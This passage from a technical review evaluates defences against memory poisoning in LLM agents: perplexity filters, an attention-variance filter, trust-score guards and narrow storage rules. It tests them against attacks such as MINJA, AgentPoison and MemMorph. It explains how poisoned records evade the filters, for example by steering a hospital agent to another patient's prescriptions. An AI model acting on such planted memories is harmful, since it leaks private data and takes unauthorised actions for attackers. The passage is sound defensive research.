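Lowering the threshold from 200 to 150 barely reduced the agent's accuracy and more than halved AgentPoison's success. Below 150, accuracy fell quickly. At 75, the agent got 15 more questions wrong out of every 100 than it did at 200, because the filter had removed records the agent needed. The fluent poison still partly survived at every threshold. The test did not include a run without a filter, so the table shows how much accuracy was lost by tightening the threshold, but not the total lost by filtering.

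Accuracy doesn't always fall as the filter gets stricter. The team also tested MINJA, an attack whose records tend to spoil the answers to unrelated questions. Accuracy under MINJA rose from 62% to 72% as the threshold dropped from 200 to 100, presumably because the filter was removing poisoned records that had spoiled answers. It then fell to 68% at a threshold of 75, as the loss of harmless records began to outweigh the benefit.

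### Three attacks at the same false positive rate

The MemMorph experiment lets readers compare attacks while the filter's effect on harmless records stays the same. The agent had to choose between a safe tool and a hazardous one, such as one that looks up a phone line's status and one that resets its settings. An attack succeeded if the agent chose the hazardous tool. The store held 300 harmless records and three poisoned ones, and the filter checked records as they were written, using the 95th-percentile threshold.

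| Attack | Success with no filter | Success with the perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.0% | 12.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 50.4% | 38.6% |
| MemMorph | 78.6% | 65.8% |

The figures without a filter are for a Llama-3-8B agent on the MetaTool benchmark. The paper doesn't specify which model the defence test used. The drop it reports for another defence implies a starting point of 78.6%, which fits both Llama-3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MetaTool. Llama-3-8B is more likely, because the paper's comparison of memory systems starts from that model's figures.

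The perplexity filter reduced the success rate of GCG, the search algorithm behind the garbled suffixes of 2023, by about three quarters. It reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG, which optimises passages so that a search will return them, by less than a quarter. The reduction was about a sixth for MemMorph, whose records read like ordinary technical notes. At least one poisoned record still reached the agent in 82.1% of tasks under MemMorph, compared with 18.7% under GCG.

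Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had kept their records' perplexity low under GPT-2, the same model that the filter used. A filter with a different reference model might have done somewhat better. But an attacker can easily guess that a filter uses GPT-2, and text with low perplexity under one language model usually has low perplexity under others.

### Why false records pass and useful ones fail

A record's perplexity has almost no connection with whether it is true. In the Aegis test, a planted exchange gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15 instead of 20. Suppose the reference model gives "20" a probability of 5% and "15" a probability of 4%. Swapping one for the other changes the perplexity of a ten-token record by about 2% if nothing else changes, which is too small a difference for any usable threshold to separate the two records.

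The false record can even have lower perplexity than the true one. If the user had 137 playlists, a planted record that gave the number as 20 would probably be more predictable. People rely on an agent's memory for details that nobody could guess, and a language model gives such details a low probability. Attackers can also have a language model write their records, as Karunanidhi did for the Aegis test, and such text tends to have lower perplexity than what people type.

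Harmless records can fail for the same reason if they contain URLs, hostnames, error codes, product numbers or rare surnames, which are hard to predict from the words before them. The benchmark paper *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026), called MemPoison-Bench here because Wang et al. chose the same title, warns that a pure perplexity filter may remove such records while leaving fluent poisoned records in place. Records in languages other than English are also likely to score high, because GPT-2 learned mostly from English text.

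These mistakes are therefore concentrated in certain kinds of records. If a filter rejected 5% of records at random, an agent that had noted a server's address several times would probably keep at least one copy. A perplexity filter may reject every copy, because they all contain the same strange string. A 5% false positive rate could then mean losing nearly every hostname, which would affect an agent that manages servers far more than the rate suggests.

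A score computed from a record alone also doesn't reflect the context in which the agent will use that record. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* that some poison may become harmful only after the agent retrieves it and reasons from it. This may partly explain the modest result in the separate MIND comparison, where perplexity filtering lowered attack success at the retrieval stage from 47% to 36% on average across four models.

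### Where the method still earns its place

Perplexity filtering is still good at catching garbled text, which remains a real form of attack. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a threshold of 75 stopped both cruder attacks completely. In the MemMorph experiment, the filter cut GCG's success rate from 53.0% to 12.4% while rejecting under 5% of the harmless records. Developers can set it up without examples of attacks, and it can catch garbled strings that no rule was written for and no classifier was trained on. It also forces attackers to write fluent records, which some methods of optimising an attack can't produce.

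Perplexity detection should help most when a memory system keeps messages word for word, as MemoryOS does with its pages. Mem0 and similar systems rewrite text before storing it, and Wang and colleagues found that this step often drops an optimised string or separates it from the false content. The filter then has fewer of these strings to catch, but it still rejects hostnames.

Deliberate rewriting may be the better defence where a developer can accept extra model calls. Wang and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase every record before storage and every question before the search. This held both of the cruder attacks to 4% or less. Accuracy on harmless questions was between 76% and 84%, compared with 72% and 75% for the perplexity filter with a threshold of 75 in the runs with those attacks. But each paraphrase takes an extra call to a large model, and a careless one can alter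 a detail that the agent needs word for word.

For a developer who does use perplexity, the tests support a loose threshold calibrated on the agent's own records. With Wang and colleagues' filter, most of the loss in accuracy came from lowering the threshold below 150. It also makes sense to review high-scoring records rather than delete them automatically. A person or a language model can easily tell a hostname from gibberish, and if only one record in twenty scores above the threshold, the review is rarely needed.

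## Attention-variance filtering: a filter built for document retrieval, applied to memory

A false record in plain English can get past a prompt filter or a perplexity threshold. But if it changes the model's answer, it may receive an unusual amount of attention. The AV Filter has the model draft an answer, then measures how much attention each record received.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues designed the filter for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages about the user's question and gives them to the model to answer from (*Through the Stealth Lens*, 2026). Agent memory uses the same kind of search, so a developer can run the filter on retrieved records with little change. An important difference is that a collection of web pages usually contains the same fact many times, while an agent may store a fact only once.

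### What attention weights are

As a language model writes each token, components called attention heads give every earlier token a weight. The weights from one head are never negative and add up to 1. The head mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions, so a token with a weight of 0.3 contributes far more than one with a weight of 0.001.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it produces 1,024 sets of attention weights for every token it generates. Choudhary and colleagues average the weights across all heads and layers to get a single number, A[i, j], for the attention from token i of the answer to token j of the input.

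In one example, the question was how many of the six planned central towers of the Sagrada Família had been completed. The correct answer was five, but a poisoned passage put the number at three, and Llama 2 answered three. A few tokens in that passage, including the "3", drew more attention than many of the harmless passages did in total. Across three datasets and two models, the most-attended token in a poisoned passage received on average between 2.6 and 6 times as much attention as the most-attended token in a harmless one.

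The filter is based on a general argument about such attacks. If one passage in ten determines the answer while the other nine support a different answer, that passage must influence the model far more than its length or its share of the passages would suggest. The model's attention should therefore be unusually concentrated on it.

### From attention to a percentage

The filter first computes a score for each passage z:

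Score(z) = Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ Top_α(z)} A[i, j].

The first sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and the second over the α tokens in the passage that received the most attention. Choudhary and colleagues tried α = 5, α = 10 and α = ∞, which counts every token. A small α keeps a long passage from getting a high score just because it has more tokens.

The filter then divides each score by the total for all k retrieved passages and multiplies by 100. The result is the normalised passage attention score, which is the passage's share of the whole set's attention. If ten passages drew equal attention, each would get 10%.

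### The filtering loop

The filter needs a threshold δ, the largest variance it allows, and a removal budget ε, the largest fraction of the passages it may discard.

1. The model reads all the passages, and the filter puts them in order of their attention scores. This reduces the effect of position, since models tend to pay slightly more attention to text near the end of the prompt.
2. The model reads the reordered passages, and the filter computes each passage's share.
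3. The filter computes the variance of the shares, which is their average squared distance from the mean.
4. If the variance is at or below δ, the filter stops and keeps every remaining passage.
5. Otherwise it removes the passage with the largest share. If the budget allows another removal, it returns to step 2 with the passages that are left.

The model then writes its final answer from the remaining passages. Even one removal takes roughly three passes through the model, to sort, score and answer. This probably explains why Liu and colleagues found that the filter nearly tripled an agent's running time.

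Choudhary and colleagues set δ to 26.2, the mean variance plus one standard deviation across clean sets of passages. They measured the variance using Llama 2 and RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news. In the main tests ε was 0.1, so the filter could remove at most one passage in ten. This limit matched the attack because each set contained exactly one poisoned passage, but a developer would have to guess the right limit.

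### How large a share sets off the filter

Suppose that one of ten passages has a share of 10 + d percent and the other nine divide the rest equally. Each of the nine then has 10 − d/9, and the variance is

(d² + 9 × (d/9)²) / 10 = d²/9.

This exceeds 26.2 when d is above about 15.4, so the filter removes the passage if its share is above about 25.4%. For example, the filter removes a passage with 30% of the attention, which gives a variance of 44.4, and keeps one with 20%, which gives 11.1.

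For k passages, the same calculation gives a variance of d²/(k − 1), where d is the excess over an equal share. If the threshold stays at 26.2, the filter becomes much stricter as the number of records falls.

| Records retrieved | Equal share | Share that sets off the filter | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 40.6% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20.0% | 30.2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10.0% | 25.4% | 2.5 |
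| 20 | 5.0% | 27.3% | 5.5 |

Liu and colleagues retrieved five memories at a time. Suppose one of the five is harmless, answers the question and holds 40% of the attention, while the others hold 15% each. Here d is 20 and the variance is 20²/4, or 100. This is almost four times the threshold, so the filter removes the most useful record in the set.

A developer could estimate a new threshold from clean retrievals in the agent's own memory. But if useful records often receive 40% of the attention, a threshold that lets them through will also let through a poisoned record with 40%.

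The filter can also miss high attention when two records share it. If two passages out of ten get 20% of the attention each and the other eight get 7.5% each, the variance is 25, just below the threshold. The filter keeps both passages, which together hold 40%, although it would have removed a single passage with 26%.

### Results on documents

Choudhary and colleagues used 100 questions from each of four datasets. Two were open-question and multiple-choice versions of RealtimeQA. The others were Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from more than one passage. The five models were Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The main results cover two attacks. One inserts a passage that tells the model what to answer, and the other, PoisonedRAG, inserts a passage that presents the wrong answer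 as fact.

The team first tested whether attention variance can distinguish poisoned sets of passages from clean ones. A detector received two sets for the same question, one clean and one with a poisoned passage, and picked the set with the higher variance as the corrupted one. Counting only attacks that had fooled the undefended model, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 99% in one setting with Llama 2 to 41% in one with Llama 3.1. The filter has a harder task than the detector because it has no clean set for comparison.

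The table shows the filter's results on three datasets with passages from Google Search. ASR here is measured on the model's final answer. Each figure is an average over the five models with every token counted (α = ∞), and the ASR figures are also averaged over the two attacks.

| Dataset | ASR, no filter | ASR, AV Filter | Clean accuracy, no filter | Clean accuracy, AV Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
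| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 24.3% | 7.5% | 61.4% | 57.7% |
| RealtimeQA, open questions | 32.5% | 6.7% | 66.0% | 61.4% |
| Natural Questions | 22.5% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 56.4% |

The paper gives slightly lower average ASRs with the filter, of 6.6%, 6.0% and 4.8%. Those figures match its detailed results only if one takes the best of the three α settings for each model and attack, and a developer could not know the best setting in advance. Either way, the filter stopped most of these attacks with a moderate loss of clean accuracy, which the paper puts at 4–6% on average.

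The AV Filter did much better than perplexity filtering in the same tests. With Mistral on the multiple-choice questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 30.0% of the time with no defence, 31.6% when the defender dropped the passage with the highest perplexity, and 8.4% with the AV Filter.

The filter also often removed harmless passages. With Mistral and Llama 2, it removed a passage from 24% of clean sets on average, and from 36% of clean sets for Natural Questions. Choudhary and colleagues accept this because a set that loses one good passage still has nine passages left.

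### Where it helped less

The filter did little to protect DeepSeek-R1 in several settings. On Natural Questions, the injected instruction succeeded 33.0% of the time without the filter and between 19.3% and 29.3% with it, depending on α. On the open RealtimeQA questions, PoisonedRAG's success rose from 17.0% to 20.3% with α = 5, though it fell to 8.6% when the filter counted every token. The filter may be weaker here because R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the filter includes that text, the few tokens that state the answer make up only a small part of the score. Many agents also write out their reasoning, so the R1 results may be a better guide to agents than the Llama 2 results.

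The choice of α made an even bigger difference when the passages came from Wikipedia. The average ASR with the filter was about 15% on both datasets tested there. For Llama 2 on Natural Questions, the injected instruction succeeded 85.6% of the time with no defence, 6.4% with α = 5 and 45.6% with α = ∞. Passage length would explain the gap between the two settings. The injected text has about 25 words, while *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports a median of 81 words for passages in this Wikipedia collection. With α = ∞, the filter counts every token, so the long harmless passages receive enough attention to hide the short poisoned one. An agent's memory can have the same mix, with one-line preferences stored beside long accounts of past tasks.

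Length can also make the filter look better than it is. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned documents and found that many used poison with an obvious cue that a real attacker could leave out. When Choudhary and colleagues tested the AV Filter, they included the false text twice in each poisoned passage to simulate a strong attack, but this made the PoisonedRAG passages about twice as long as the harmless ones. Counting every token gave the best detection in 10 of 12 settings for PoisonedRAG. For the injected instructions, which were about as long as a harmless passage or shorter, it was the sole best choice in only 2 of 12. Length or repetition therefore probably accounts for some of the success against PoisonedRAG, but not all of it, since the filter also caught most of the injected instructions. Choudhary and colleagues do report false positives, which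 12 of the 21 surveyed evaluations do not.

A simpler defence did almost as well as the AV Filter. It used the search model ColBERTv2 to rank the passages by relevance and removed the top one. It stopped more of the injected instructions than the AV Filter in 8 of 9 settings, and more of the PoisonedRAG attacks in 3 of 9. In these tests, the poisoned passage was often the one that addressed the question most directly. A defender with ten web pages can do without that passage, but in an agent's memory it may be the record the user needs.

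The paper also tested attackers who had full access to the model and tuned each passage to evade the filter. They succeeded in up to 35% of cases, using up to five hours of computing per question.

### Later evidence for and against the premise

Other researchers have found that poisoned text does draw unusual attention. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, gave Llama 3.1 five documents, two of them poisoned with PoisonedRAG, and measured how evenly the model spread its attention. The model concentrated its attention on the poisoned documents. A simple classifier trained on such measurements reached an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three datasets. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

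But Kumar and Sahaym found that the poisoned documents in that test had 119 to 162 words, while the clean ones all had 100, so word count alone could separate them almost perfectly. Ren and colleagues divided each document's attention by its length, which removes the simplest form of the bias. But their classifier also used measurements on single tokens, which may still have reflected length.

*When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) measured attention in a team of agents that share a memory of past tasks. When the agents retrieved a poisoned record, it received 2.60 times as much attention as the rest of the memory. The measurement comes from the open model Gemma4-31B, because the main experiments used gpt-5.4-nano, a closed model whose attention weights are not available. This supports the filter's premise for one attack. Judging the filter would also require knowing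 how much attention a harmless record gets when it is the one relevant to the task.

The filter has done less well in later tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested it in *InceptionRAG* on Natural Questions, with two poisoned passages in every ten. Three older attacks succeeded 9% to 17% of the time, but an attack that split the harm across both passages succeeded 72.3% of the time, down from 88.0% with no defense. On agent memory, Liu and colleagues found that the filter lowered attack success at the retrieval stage for one open model and raised it for another.

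### The four assumptions in an agent's memory

Choudhary and colleagues list four assumptions behind the filter. They tested these assumptions on documents, so judging how far they hold for agent memory relies largely on analysis rather than measurement.

**Poison is a minority of what the search returns.** This assumption is reasonable for web search, where an attacker would have to get many pages into the top results, but it is less safe for memory. In the Aegis test, the planted exchanges were a minority of the 15 records the model read, but they outnumbered the genuine record that contained the answer. If the search had returned only five records, the planted ones could have been a majority. Even two planted records would be a problem, because they can split the attention between them and keep the variance low.

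The paper assumes that the harmless passages agree on the answer and that at least two of them support it, so the filter can remove one without losing the truth. Agent memory often breaks this assumption by design, since systems such as Mem0 merge related facts and tend to keep each one only once. When the vegetarian user asks about dinner, the diet record should determine the answer, so it may well draw 40% of the attention. If it does, the filter removes it and the assistant suggests chicken. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove the harmless passages that carry the correct answer when there are very few of them, but this is the normal case in a personal memory.

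The AV Filter needs the model's attention weights, which a company can read if it runs its own model but usually can't if it pays for access to a closed one. For GPT-4o, Choudhary and colleagues had Mistral 7B read the same passages and used its attention weights instead. On the open RealtimeQA questions, this cut the success rate of the injected instruction from 33.4% to between 4.8% and 7.0%. Liu and colleagues left the AV Filter out of their tests on DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-4o-mini because they couldn't read those models' attention weights, although they used Llama 3.1 as a stand-in when they ran their own defence on the same models. A stand-in should work best on short factual questions, where a poisoned passage is likely to mislead both models in the same way. In a long task, the small model might take different steps from the large one, and its attention would then do little to explain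 why the large model acted as it did.

**The filter assumes that the attack targets the content of the answer.** It relies on the poisoned passage and the answer sharing words, such as the "3" in the Sagrada Família example. An agent can do harm without any such match. Liu and colleagues describe a planted memory that tells a customer-service agent to approve urgent refunds without verification. The harm comes from a step the agent skips, so no token in its output corresponds to it. The assumption comes closer to holding when the agent copies something from the record, such as an account number. The tool call then repeats those tokens, and attention from them should point back to the record. But if the filter scores the agent's whole output, including its reasoning, those few tokens may hardly affect the total.

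The AV Filter also needs a draft before it can measure anything. A chatbot can discard a bad draft without harm, but an agent's draft may be an instruction to send money. The software would therefore have to hold back every tool call until the filter had finished, at each step of the task.

### Attention and cause

Choudhary and colleagues use attention as a proxy for a passage's influence because it takes little compute and the evidence suggests that existing attacks tend to leave traces in it. They say they don't treat it as a causal measure. A record can draw much more or much less attention than its effect on the agent's behavior would suggest.

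*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both possibilities with an agent that books a flight. The agent retrieves five memories. One is a harmless decoy that scores high for attention, perplexity and relevance. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's address for the payment step. The agent sends the user's credentials to that address and reports that the booking succeeded. An AV Filter with a budget of one record would remove the decoy and leave the harmful record in place. This is an illustration on which Pan and colleagues did not run the AV Filter, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

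The paper describes a way to measure cause directly. The software returns the agent to its state just before an action, rewrites one memory to remove the suspicious part, and lets the agent continue. If the harmful action disappears, that memory was responsible. This handles the refund example because it compares the agent's actions and doesn't need matching words. But it has to replay all the later steps of the task separately for each retrieved memory, which is too slow for an agent in use.

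Pan and colleagues therefore ran the replays in advance and trained a model to predict their results. On three benchmarks, the predictor flagged between 48% and 73% of the memories that had changed the agent's behaviour for the worse, at a false positive rate of 10%. Such memories made up about 3% to 11% of those retrieved, so that rate would still produce many false alarms. The predictor also relied on a record of what the agent had done so far. Without that record, its score for ranking dangerous memories above the rest fell on every benchmark, in one case from 0.61 to 0.47 (a perfect score is 1).

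## Query-only injection: records that the agent writes itself

In most of the tests so far, false text entered memory much as the attacker had worded it. In MINJA, a memory injection attack, the agent writes the records itself. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions and reads the answers, with no access to the memory store. Dong, Xu and colleagues tested the attack on agents for hospital records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025).

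### A finished task becomes an example

The hospital agent, EHRAgent, answers a question about a patient by writing out its reasoning and then code that searches the patient database. It saves the question, reasoning and code together as one record. When a similar question arrives, the software retrieves a few of the most similar records and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. All users share one store, so the agent can use a record from one doctor's question as an example when it answers another doctor's.

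The attacker words questions about patient A so that the agent's reasoning leads to patient B's data, and the agent saves the results as usual. When a doctor later asks for patient A's prescriptions, the search returns the poisoned records, the model imitates their reasoning, and the doctor receives patient B's prescriptions.

The agent follows its normal procedure throughout the attack. EHRAgent stores every task because its users don't judge whether the task was done correctly. The shopping agent, RAP, stores only tasks that the user judges correct, but here the user is the attacker.

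For each agent and dataset, Dong and colleagues chose nine targets, such as patients, drugs or products, that they tried to make the agent confuse with others. They mixed 10 or 15 attack questions per target with 30 or 50 harmless questions from other users, then asked up to 30 new questions about the target. MIMIC-III and eICU are collections of real hospital records, Webshop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

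| Agent and dataset | Model | ISR | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, Webshop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question answering, MMLU | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

ISR averages 98.2% and ASR averages 76.8%. ASR here is the share of test questions where the agent's reasoning followed the attacker's. Performance on other questions fell by less than 2 percentage points on average for the hospital and shopping agents, and by 10 points on MMLU. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack on a hospital agent. Wang and colleagues saw more damage to unrelated questions in their perplexity tests, so the amount of damage probably depends on the agent.

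### What a filter at the database receives

Suppose a filter checks each record just before it enters the store. A MINJA record has the same fields in the same order as every other record. It comes from the agent's own software, and its reasoning has the agent's usual style because the same model wrote it. The question is one a doctor might ask. The reasoning gives a plausible administrative explanation for looking under B's number, since hospital data does get moved and relabelled.

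Dong and colleagues argue that moderation tools such as Llama Guard will miss the attack in both the user's messages and the agent's replies, because these contain plausible reasoning about an ordinary task. They expect memory sanitisation (removing suspicious records from the store) to fail for the same reason. Giving old records less weight wouldn't help much either, because the attacker can send queries shortly before the victim does.

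Perplexity detection would probably have trouble detecting these records too, because the agent's own text is fluent. The AV Filter probably would as well, because on MMLU an average of 1.8 of the 5 retrieved records were malicious, and those records could split the attention between them.

The record's text doesn't include the two facts that would expose it: whether patient A's data really is under B's number, and who asked the question that produced the record. The first could be checked only against the hospital's database. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar loss of information when an agent takes notes on a web page. Once the agent has put the page into its own words, the note reads like the agent's own harmless memory, and a filter that inspects the note can't detect that the content came from an untrusted site. Source labels are meant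 to preserve the information about where a record came from.

The user's messages are a better place to look for an attack than the final record, because the attacker has to steer the agent and the steering may be visible in those messages even if little of it remains in the record. The plausibility of the records is also only a reason to expect filters to miss them, and Liu and colleagues have since measured how well several defences work against MINJA.

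### Six harmless records

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested whether MINJA still works when the memory already contains good examples. They used a hospital agent with one pair of patients, one test question and 50 versions of the attack, each with two attack messages. The search returned up to three records.

With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent started with six harmless records, four on general health questions and two about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and 0% on Llama.

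The paper's ISR figures are harder to use because they probably don't measure the same thing for both models. With the six records in place, ISR was 26.67% for GPT-4o-mini and 99.95% for Llama. The paper explains the first figure by whether the search retrieved the poison, and the second by whether the agent stored it.

Doubling the number of attack messages to four did not significantly change the success rate. Retrieving more records raised it, because poisoned records that had ranked too low now reached the model. As the retrieval limit rose from 3 to 5 to 10, the success rate went from 6% to 20% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini, and from 0% to 13.33% to 27.27% on Llama. A developer who raises the limit to give the agent more context also weakens this protection.

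Sunil and colleagues' experiment does not justify their inference that the attack would have great difficulty in a hospital system with millions of records. Their attacker sent two to four messages, compared with 15 per target in the original hospital tests. They also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, so any extra words in a poisoned record lowered its rank. Dong and colleagues ranked records by embedding similarity, which is less sensitive to extra words.

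The total number of records may also matter less than how many concern the same patient. Two of the six records did, and they were probably the most useful competitors because they contained the patient's number. A newly admitted patient would have no such records, even if the hospital held millions on other people.

### A leakage rate of zero

Sunil and colleagues also built a two-layer defence. The first layer screens the user's messages and the agent's output with keywords, code checks and a language model. The second gives each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores it only if the score is high enough. The score depends partly on whether the answer matches the correct one in the dataset, a check that a working hospital couldn't make for a new question. At retrieval time, the defence lowers the scores of old records and ignores any below a threshold.

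The team made two runs of 101 attack queries each. In the first, GPT-4o-mini served as both agent and guard, and 23 candidate records reached the second layer. The defence rejected all 23, the highest of which scored 0.4. The paper reports a leakage rate of 0%, meaning no poisoned record entered memory, but also reports that the defence rejected harmless records.

An agent with no memory would have the same leakage rate. The second layer blocked only 2 of the 101 attack queries, and according to the paper, the guard had probably intercepted many of the others. If those counts are complete, the other 21 rejected records were harmless, which would make the layer's false positive rate 100%. Two rejections are also very weak evidence that the layer recognises poison, since a filter that missed half of all poisoned records would still reject both a quarter of the time. Because the memory stayed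 empty, the run couldn't test the retrieval-time filter.

Screening at write time can be less strict than this. Bhowmik's judge blocked only 0.4% of harmless messages, but that study included no attacks.

The second run used Gemini-2.0-Flash as both agent and guard. Of the 151 candidates that reached the second layer, it stored 82, all with a perfect score of 1.0. Of these, 54 (about two thirds) were poisoned and 28 were harmless. The retrieval-time filter would have kept all 82 at a threshold of 0.5.

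The blind spot described above explains only part of this failure, because all 54 poisoned records contained a marker phrase that was on the guard's own list of suspicious keywords. The model had apparently accepted the attacker's justification and trusted the records anyway. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the layer measured the model's confidence rather than safety. They suggest using a database that the agent can't alter to check any claim that redirects one patient's number to another.

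### Four ways to write a record

MINJA works through a user's questions. Dash and colleagues studied outsiders who can only place text where an agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a file. Their study leaves out malicious users and shared memory, so it doesn't test MINJA, but it covers more of the ways in which an agent comes to write a poisoned record. They distinguish four write channels:

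- **Explicit instruction:** a text tells the agent to save something, and the agent saves what it was told.
- **Standing rule:** the system prompt tells the agent to save relevant information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- **Compaction:** the context window fills up or the session ends, and the model summarises the history into memory.
- **Experience to procedure:** the agent finishes a task and turns the steps into a reusable skill.

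A MINJA record is closest to the fourth, since it is a finished task that the agent keeps for reuse.

Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine structural weaknesses.

| Level | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It can't reliably separate instructions from data | Instruction |
| Model | It loses track of which source a statement came from | Standing rule, compaction |
| Prompt | The rule on what to save is vague | Standing rule |
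| Prompt | The compaction prompt treats all sources alike | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and storage | Instruction, standing rule, compaction |
| System | Trusted and untrusted text share one context window | Instruction, standing rule, compaction |
| System | An outsider can trigger compaction by supplying long text | Compaction |
| System | Nothing checks a new skill before the agent saves it | Procedure |
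| System | The agent treats each run without errors as proof that a skill works | Procedure |

A write-time filter adds the two missing checks but leaves the other seven weaknesses in place. The last of these makes a poisoned skill harder to remove over time. As the agent revises the skill, later steps may come to depend on the harmful step, so a developer who finds it months later may be unable to delete it without breaking the rest.

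### Two agents and four detectors

The team's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. OpenClaw and Hermes both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

On average, the harmful content entered OpenClaw's memory in 34.25% of attempts and Hermes's in 66.67%. It then affected later behaviour in 17.40% of those cases on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from how they are built. Hermes has a looser rule on what to save and loads its saved memory at the start of every session.

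The gap was widest for plain false statements written to look like useful knowledge, which entered OpenClaw's memory in 8.33% of attempts and Hermes's in 64.50%.

Dash and colleagues also report how often the four prompt-injection defences mentioned earlier detect strong-signal and weak-signal attacks. Strong-signal attacks contain visible cues, such as an instruction to remember something, while weak-signal attacks look like ordinary facts or accounts of past tasks. The team then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning.

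| Defence | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

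Every defence caught fewer weak-signal attacks than strong ones, and all of them missed more than half of the weak ones. That includes PromptArmor, which uses a large model, so model size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brings no meaningful improvement, which seems too harsh. After retraining, CommandSans caught more attacks and its false positive rate fell from 45.00% to 8.67%. PIGuard, a small classifier, more than doubled its detection of weak-signal attacks, though it raised more false alarms. Dash and colleagues' claim that such attacks are indistinguishable from legitimate content is also too strong, since several defences caught over 40% of them. But a language model wrote the test cases from templates, so a retrained classifier may partly have learned to recognise the templates. False statements written by a human attacker could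 well be harder to detect.

### Narrow rules on what an agent may store

Dash and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest defence, which is to set precise limits on what an agent may store. Under a vague rule such as "save anything important", any document could be a candidate for memory. A narrow rule lets the filter check whether the agent may store that kind of statement, which is often easier than checking whether the statement is true. For example, if an assistant may save a user's food preferences but not login procedures, the filter can reject a false login procedure without investigating it.

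Their evidence for this is OpenClaw's lower attack rates. It is suggestive, but the two agents also differ in how they summarise and retrieve memories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built explicit rules for an office assistant at three levels of strictness. At the first level, a language model simply decides whether a record is likely to be useful. At the second, it gives the record four scores between 0 and 1, for the reliability of its origin (o), trust in the information (r), how far it resembles an instruction (t) and usefulness (u). Ordinary code then computes

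U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t × (1 − o),

and stores the record only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

An instruction from an untrusted sender has t = 1.0 and o = 0.2, so V is 0.8 and the code rejects it. A statement of fact has t = 0, so V is zero whoever sent it. If the model rates the statement as essential, U is at least 0.6 and the code stores it, even if the trust score is zero. The second level can therefore store false statements from untrusted senders, even though it blocks their instructions.

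The third level uses a seven-point checklist and rejects a record outright if it is too risky, for instance because it could redirect messages or leak information. A second model then looks for signs that an attacker has manipulated the first model. These checks should stop more false facts, but they may also reject useful preferences, because the risk item gives its lowest score to records that could change the agent's behaviour. A record that the user is vegetarian, for example, is meant to change what the agent does.

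Torres and colleagues report that their rules, combined with a retrieval-time screen, greatly reduced the success of attacks through emails and calendar invitations while preserving the agent's usefulness. But the rules treat the user as fully trusted. In the second-level formula, a statement from the user has o = 1.0, so V is zero even if the statement is an instruction. The rules would therefore do little against MINJA, where the attacker is a user.

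A rule against MINJA would have to limit what the agent keeps from its own work. For example, a hospital agent could save its database code with the patient's number left blank. The agent could still use the record to look up a prescription, but it couldn't learn from it to swap one patient for another. This wouldn't help when the agent needs to remember the name, as with a drug or a product. Dong and colleagues recommend isolating users' memories, which would keep an attacker's records away from other users unless the attacker took over an account. With isolated memories, though, the hospital's agent could no longer use one doctor's work to help another.

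Other restrictions also have drawbacks. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes limiting trusted memory to structured entries with little authority over the agent, but acknowledges that these entries can express less than free text. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) tested separating memories by role and found that this reduced attacks through stored policies but didn't eliminate them.

### How far a full memory protects the agent

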